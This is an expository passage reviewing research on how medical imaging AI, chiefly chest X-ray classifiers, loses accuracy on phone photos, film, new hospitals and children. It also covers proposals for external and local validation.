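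In *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* (2021), Kuo, Tsai and colleagues tested a wider range of phones and people. They trained a network on X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested it on photos of X-rays from Boston and Stanford. Three participants used eight phones and eight monitors to take the main photos. Nine medical residents then displayed the Stanford X-rays on their own screens and photographed them with their own phones, as if sending them to a radiologist.

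The researchers used the word "recalibration" for retraining on simulated photos. They wrote software that added eight kinds of distortion to digital X-rays, including blur, moiré and overexposure. They adjusted its settings until the results resembled 175 real photos, then trained a new network on the altered images. For comparison, they fine-tuned the original network on 1,759 real photos and trained another on those photos alone. The table shows the average AUCs over six findings, the usual five plus pneumothorax.

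| Model and test images | Boston X-rays | Stanford X-rays | Stanford X-rays photographed by residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model on digital images | 0.86 | 0.75 | – |
| Original model on photos | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuned on real photos, tested on photos | – | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Trained only on real photos, tested on photos | – | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Trained on simulated photos, tested on photos | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

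Retraining the model on simulated photos recovered most or all of the average loss in performance. The retrained model also gave much more consistent answers than the original when a physician photographed the same 202 X-rays with ten combinations of phone, screen and lighting.

However, retraining did not solve the problem of moving to a new hospital. The original model scored 0.86 on digital images from Boston and 0.75 on digital images from Stanford, a larger drop than switching from digital images to photos caused at either hospital. Differences in patients and labels may explain part of this drop, but a model that works well on phone photos can still do badly at a new hospital. Kuo and colleagues recommended retraining on photos from the local population.

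Kuo's team also questioned the small loss in CheXpedition, noting that it used few photos and a limited set of findings. They said they saw a similarly small loss only when they tested CheXpedition's five findings on images from the training hospital. Their published results for the Boston model do not support this, since it lost about 0.10 on those findings. Another possible explanation for CheXpedition's smaller loss is that it tested ensembles, while Kuo's team tested a single network.

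### Straightening the photo

A phone held at an angle turns a rectangular X-ray into an uneven four-sided shape. The change is called a projective transformation, and eight numbers describe it. If *(u, v)* is a point on the original X-ray, its position *(x, y)* in the photo is

x = (au + bv + c) / (gu + hv + 1)

y = (du + ev + f) / (gu + hv + 1)

An earlier method by Chong and colleagues could correct only the simpler case in which *g* and *h* are zero, so parallel edges stay parallel. It reached an AUC of 0.865 on a set of monitor photos, compared with 0.801 without straightening and 0.887 after perfect straightening. Their 2022 straightening network, the Projective Transformation Rectification Network (PTRN), estimates all eight numbers.

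They had no large collection of photos with known distortions to train it on, so they made one. Their software took X-rays from CheXpert, warped them by random amounts, placed them on everyday pictures and added blur, noise and changes in lighting. In about 30% of cases, it first put a dark border around the X-ray to imitate a monitor. Because the software recorded the distortion it applied, they had the correct answer for every image.

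On real photos of film, the area that PTRN identified as the X-ray overlapped the true area by 89.2%. Without the artificial borders and the blur, noise and lighting changes, the overlap was 81.5%. An ensemble that used PTRN won the CheXphoto competition. Its AUC on film was 0.850, compared with 0.762 for the best entry from any other team.

Chong and colleagues concluded that PTRN could eliminate the entire drop in performance caused by the camera's angle. On the validation images, their single classifier with PTRN scored 0.893 on both the monitor photos and the digital originals. On the hidden test set, it still scored slightly lower on the photos (0.880) than on the originals (0.896).

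The angle is not the only problem. Kuo's team straightened their photos with a commercial scanning app before testing, and their original model still lost 0.08 to 0.09 on average. CheXphoto's monitor test photos all came from one model of phone, which may explain why correcting the angle was nearly enough there.

### Film in tuberculosis screening

More recent studies have tested commercial TB software on photos of film, which is closer to conditions in the clinics CheXphoto was meant for. In *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs*, Ridhi, Robert and colleagues (2024) compared the results of a program called qXR on digital X-rays and on phone photos of the same X-rays printed on film. They used 1,278 pairs of images from patients in Bihar, India. Some of the researchers worked for Qure.ai, which makes qXR.

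qXR agreed with the radiologists' majority reading of the digital images on 92.2% of positive cases when it read the digital files and 90.8% when it read the photos. On negative cases, it agreed on 82.1% and 79.2%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the output did not differ. But they had said beforehand that a difference of five percentage points would matter, and the confidence interval for the difference on negative cases runs up to 5.9 points, so a five-point loss remains possible.

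Unlike CheXternal, this study also had radiologists read both versions. One radiologist gave the same answer for the film photo and the digital image in 92.6% of pairs, another in only 76.4%, and the software in 90.5%. Radiologists can disagree with themselves when they read the same image twice, so the photos may not have caused all of the changed answers. Even so, the results suggest that a comparison with radiologists depends heavily on which radiologists take part.

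In January 2026, Codlin, Dao and colleagues published *Bridging the analog divide*, an independent test of Genki, TB software made by the Indian company DeepTek. They used X-rays taken at screening events in Ho Chi Minh City from 1,466 adults, 58 of whom had TB. Genki's AUC was 0.94 on digital files and 0.92 on photos of printed film, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The drop in accuracy on photos was clearer when the researchers set Genki's threshold to find 91.4% of the TB cases. Its specificity was then 89.3% on digital files and 81.1% on photos. Among the 1,408 people without TB, that is about 115 more false alarms, each of which could lead to an unnecessary laboratory test. On photos, Genki narrowly met the World Health Organization's target for this kind of screening, which is at least 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

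Genki nevertheless did better than the ten local TB clinicians who read the digital images. The clinicians found 79.0% of cases on average, with a specificity of 84.8%. At about the same sensitivity, Genki had a specificity of 92.1% on the photos. The researchers chose Genki's thresholds using the correct answers, so it might do worse in a clinic that set its own threshold. They also counted people as free of TB, without a sputum test, if a radiologist and another AI program had both found the X-ray normal, so any cases that both missed would count as healthy.

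These results are much better than the scores on film in the CheXphoto competition, but the photos were also easier. Codlin and colleagues put each film on a light box in a dark room and mounted the phone on a tripod. In Bihar, staff followed similar instructions without the tripod. Both studies used film prints of digital X-rays, so neither tested old analog film. Codlin's team described its result as a proof of concept and called for tests under ordinary clinic conditions.

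### General-purpose models

*MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested five AI models that can answer questions about many kinds of images, using 40 kinds of image distortion across eight types of medical imaging. On questions about the images, the specialized medical models' scores fell by less than 20%, while the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model from Google, fell by 54%. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about cardiomegaly, edema and pleural effusion on CheXpert X-rays. Neither study compared chest X-rays with phone photos of the same X-rays, a comparison that CheXphoto made possible in 2020.

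## Rajpurkar's case for validation before clinical use, and the evidence since (2022–2026)

Rajpurkar had already called for clinical trials and prospective studies, which collect results on new patients as they arrive, in the 2020 and 2021 papers. He developed the argument further at Harvard Medical School, where he leads a research lab.

In a January 2023 interview with NEJM AI Grand Rounds, Rajpurkar said his lab aimed to make medical AI intelligent, safe and useful. He said "the big safety question of today" was whether a model would work on different patients, in new places and in new clinical settings. To show that a model was useful, he said, researchers would have to link its use to better results for patients. He thought a good interface or better timing could achieve some of that improvement without an especially capable model.

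Rajpurkar admitted that much of the evidence on safety was anecdotal. Companies were telling researchers that they had to retrain their models at new hospitals, but outsiders had no public data to check this. His own tests had been more encouraging, since the CheXternal models kept up with radiologists on NIH X-rays without retraining, though the NIH was only one new institution.

### Medical AI Data for All

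As a solution, Rajpurkar proposed Medical AI Data for All (MAIDA), a public collection of X-rays from hospitals around the world. Each hospital would share a small number of images, and his team would standardize them. Anyone could then run a model on the collection to see where the model failed.

Hospitals rarely share images, so developers train most models on data from a few hospitals. Rajpurkar blamed the lack of sharing on security concerns, the cost of data systems and dependence on particular suppliers, according to VentureBeat's *The future of AI and medical imaging from Nvidia to Harvard*.

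A Lancet journal later published the plan. HTN's trade-press report *Journal establishes framework for global medical-imaging data sharing* describes four stages. A hospital first meets the team and agrees to take part. It then obtains ethics and data-sharing approval, using the team's templates. Next, it selects about 100 scans according to set rules and removes details that could identify patients. Finally, it uploads the scans through a link.

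Rajpurkar Lab's *MAIDA* page lists three uses for the X-rays. Two are checking the position of endotracheal tubes, which carry air into the windpipe, in adult and newborn intensive care. Staff misplace 7% to 15.5% of these tubes. The third is detecting pneumonia in emergency departments. These tasks are narrower and more practical than the five in the CheXpert challenge because each informs a particular decision in a particular ward.

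A hundred scans per hospital is enough to expose a model that fails badly, but too few to measure a moderate drop in performance. If 10 of a hospital's 100 scans show a misplaced tube and a model finds eight, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. The collection would be more useful for showing how much results vary across many hospitals than for deciding whether to clear a model for use in any one of them.

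HTN reported that the researchers expected to release the first data in 2024. The lab's page describes the project's aims but does not name a released data set.

### The 2023 review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*

Rajpurkar and Lungren (2023) made the argument most fully in *The Current and Future State of AI Interpretation of Medical Images*. Matthew Lungren had worked with Rajpurkar since the early Stanford X-ray projects and by 2023 also worked at Microsoft.

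By then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved more than 200 commercial AI products for radiology, yet the authors put AI's share of the American market at only about 2%. They argued that a critical question had to be answered before wider use: "Will they work for all patients?" Developers often did not test models outside the setting where the training data came from. Even FDA-approved products had rarely been tested prospectively or in several clinical settings, and there were very few randomized trials. Rajpurkar was also a corresponding author of a review of randomized trials of medical AI by Han, Acosta and colleagues (2023).

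Rajpurkar and Lungren cited studies in which models for outlining brain tumors and reading chest X-rays did worse at new hospitals. Their most detailed example was a commercial program for detecting neck fractures, which performed worse in practice than its maker had reported to the FDA. The drop was large enough to limit the program's usefulness, and the patient's age, the type of fracture and wear in the spine all affected its errors. These examples show that serious losses in performance happen, but not how often.

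The authors proposed three kinds of safeguard, one of which was to test doctors and AI together. Researchers usually test a model on its own, as Rajpurkar had in CheXpedition and CheXternal, but a hospital needs to know whether its doctors make better decisions with the model's help. The evidence was mixed. AI help generally benefited less experienced doctors more, and in some studies the AI alone did better than a radiologist using it.

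They also asked for more transparency. Most commercial products had no peer-reviewed evidence that they worked. Many published reports on FDA-cleared devices left out the number of patients, their demographics or the equipment that took the images, so a hospital could not tell whether the test patients resembled its own. They recommended reporting checklists and more public data sets, but warned that large academic hospitals already supplied too much of the public data.

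The last safeguard was to monitor models after hospitals install them. A model that works at first can get worse as diseases become more or less common, hospitals buy new scanners or doctors change their habits. Rajpurkar and Lungren suggested collecting feedback from doctors and regularly retraining models on new data. They noted that regulators may hinder retraining by restricting changes to a model after approving it.

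### How often models lose accuracy elsewhere

The broadest count comes from a systematic review by Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), which Gao summarized in the same journal in *Exploring Model Generalizability*. Among 6,018 papers on deep learning in radiology, the reviewers found 83 that tested a model on outside data. Of the algorithms in those papers, 81% did worse on outside data than on their own data. Performance, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by at least 0.05 for 49% of the algorithms and by at least 0.10 for 24%.

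By this measure, Rajpurkar's results were good but not exceptional. The mean AUC of the ten models in CheXpedition fell by 0.027 from Stanford to the NIH. That would place them among the 81% that did worse, but also among the 51% that lost less than 0.05 or nothing. The review's figures have the same weakness as any comparison of raw scores from two hospitals.

A more recent chest X-ray study found much larger losses. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of network on each of four public data sets and tested every network on all four. The data came from Stanford (CheXpert), a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR), the NIH and a Spanish hospital (PadChest). The table gives the lowest and highest AUC among the seven networks, averaged over six labels: pneumonia, pneumothorax, cardiomegaly, lung cancer, pleural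 effusion and "no finding".

| Training data | Stanford test | Boston test | NIH test | Spain test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.742–0.848 | 0.561–0.696 | 0.475–0.613 | 0.543–0.880 |
| Boston | 0.498–0.582 | 0.760–0.893 | 0.475–0.741 | 0.485–0.860 |
| NIH | 0.484–0.538 | 0.506–0.685 | 0.869–0.921 | 0.723–0.895 |
| Spain | 0.533–0.646 | 0.480–0.681 | 0.806–0.830 | 0.923–0.944 |

The score fell in 81 of the 84 tests on outside data, often to about the level of guessing. The size of the fall is hard to predict from the hospitals involved. Networks trained in Spain did well on NIH images, but those trained at Stanford did badly. Two closely related networks trained on the same Stanford images scored 0.828 and 0.816 at Stanford, but 0.590 and 0.880 in Spain.

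Differences between hospitals probably explain only part of these losses. CheXpedition's Stanford-trained models lost little on NIH images, so moving between these two institutions does not alone reduce a model to guessing. Rafferty and Rajan used single networks instead of ensembles. They kept only X-rays taken from back to front and discarded many images to balance the labels, which left about 11,300 Stanford images for training, a twentieth of CheXpert. They trained each network with a single random seed, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

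Their test of fixed thresholds is closer to what a hospital would experience. They set each network's thresholds on data from its home hospital and kept them everywhere else. One Stanford-trained network had an average sensitivity of 0.708 and specificity of 0.717 at home. In Boston its sensitivity rose to 0.931, but its specificity fell to 0.242, so on average it raised a false alarm on about three quarters of the images without a given finding. The network that Chapagai and colleagues moved from the NIH to Stanford instead missed almost every case of edema. A hospital therefore can't assume that an imported threshold will cause false alarms rather than missed cases.

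### Newer models and younger patients

Rajpurkar and Lungren had hoped that a new generation of "generalist" medical AI models would reduce the problem. They expected these models to handle many tasks and kinds of data, and thought they might adapt to a new place or population with only a handful of examples. They also warned that nobody knew whether these models would make the existing problems with validation worse.

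Inácio, Proença and Neves tested part of that hope in *From Adults to Children* (2026). They adapted eight models using about 12,000 X-rays of adults, then tested them on X-rays of adults and children. Six were foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets and then adapt to particular tasks, and two were older networks. The researchers tried three levels of adaptation, from training only a final layer to retraining the whole image-reading part of the model.

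Every model's AUC was more than 0.10 lower on children than on adults, whichever method the researchers used. RAD-DINO, a model trained specifically on chest X-rays, had the best result on children, 0.798, compared with 0.924 on adults. One of the older networks, after full retraining, scored 0.884 on adults and 0.664 on children. The strongest foundation models therefore had smaller drops than the older networks.

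The children's images also came from a different data set and were labeled differently. One radiologist labeled each child's X-ray, while the adult training images counted as positive if any of three radiologists reported the disease. The researchers acknowledged that they could not separate the effect of age from other differences between the data sets. They did not train the models on any children's X-rays, so they did not test whether a handful would have been enough.

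### How the answer key changes the result

These studies may disagree with CheXternal partly because they used different reference standards. Rafferty and Rajan relied mostly on labels that programs had extracted from written reports, while CheXternal used radiologists' readings of the images.

Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, measured how much it matters whether labels come from the X-ray images or the written reports. They collected X-rays and reports from 650 patient studies at Cambridge University Hospitals in England. Two consultant radiologists labeled the images without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants separately labeled the reports without seeing the images.

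One model, trained only on CheXpert, had an AUC of 0.90 for consolidation when the researchers scored it against the image labels, and 0.77 when they scored it against the report labels. They used the same group of patients both times and did not retrain the model. The gap of 0.13 is larger than the loss that Yu and colleagues counted as substantial, even though the hospital had not changed.

Reports include information that images do not. Consolidation can look much like other kinds of cloudiness in the lung, so a radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever may report consolidation where someone who sees only the image would not. In Cambridge, one consultant's report labels included 148 cases of consolidation, and the image labels did not confirm 93 of them. A model given only the image will therefore match the image labels more easily.

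The effect varied by disease. For atelectasis, the model scored 0.73 against the image labels and 0.68 or 0.73 against the reports, depending on which consultant had labeled them. The consultants agreed poorly when they looked for atelectasis on the images, with a kappa of 0.15 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.80 when they labeled the reports. A score against image labels can therefore depend on who labeled the images.

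This helps explain why CheXternal's models did well at the NIH while others did badly on report labels. CheXternal's radiologists also saw only the images, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair. But the result applies to reading images in isolation, which is a narrower task than writing a report.

The choice of models probably also matters. CheXternal tested leading competition entries on common findings, while the later studies tested ordinary networks or looked at rarer diseases or different kinds of patients. CheXternal is good evidence that a strong model can stay accurate at a new institution, but weak evidence that whichever model a hospital buys will do so.

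### Testing at every hospital instead

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argued in *All models are local* that external validation is the wrong final test. A good result at one outside hospital applies only to that hospital's patients at that time. Researchers also tend to use whatever outside data they can get, which may come from places very unlike those where a company will sell the model.

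Their main example was Epic's program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, reported an AUC between 0.73 and 0.83 using data from three health systems. Later studies elsewhere found only 0.60 to 0.64. Epic then announced that it would adapt a new version to the patients at each site.

They proposed "recurring local validation". Before using a model, a hospital would test it on its own past patients. It would then run the model in "silent mode", recording the output and comparing it with what turned out to be true. Staff could use the results to adjust the model and would repeat the checks for as long as the hospital used it.

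The Epic case shows that three health systems were too few to establish how the program would perform everywhere. It also supports external validation, because researchers found the problem by testing the program at other hospitals. Without those tests, each customer would have had to find the problem on its own.

Some of the argument also applies less directly to X-rays. Youssef and colleagues were most concerned about models that use information on how a hospital delivers care, which varies from place to place. A chest X-ray model uses only pixels, and a collapsed lung looks much the same in any country. But pixels can reveal how a hospital works, as Zech's study and Rajpurkar's ultrasound project showed.

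In practice the two positions overlap. Rajpurkar and Lungren also wanted hospitals to keep checking models after installing them and to retrain them when conditions change. The two sides disagree about what should happen before installation. Youssef and colleagues wrote that external validation "may not even be necessary", whereas MAIDA would make outside testing much broader. MAIDA could also serve as a set of small local tests, at least for the hospitals that contribute images, although those images would gradually go out of date.

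A hospital can find out whether a threshold works on its own patients only by testing locally, and the failures in Boston and at Stanford show why that matters. But local testing requires correct labels for local images. A large teaching hospital can ask its radiologists to label a few hundred X-rays every year, but a clinic that wants AI because it has no radiologist cannot do this without outside help. It would have to rely more on tests at other hospitals with similar patients and equipment.
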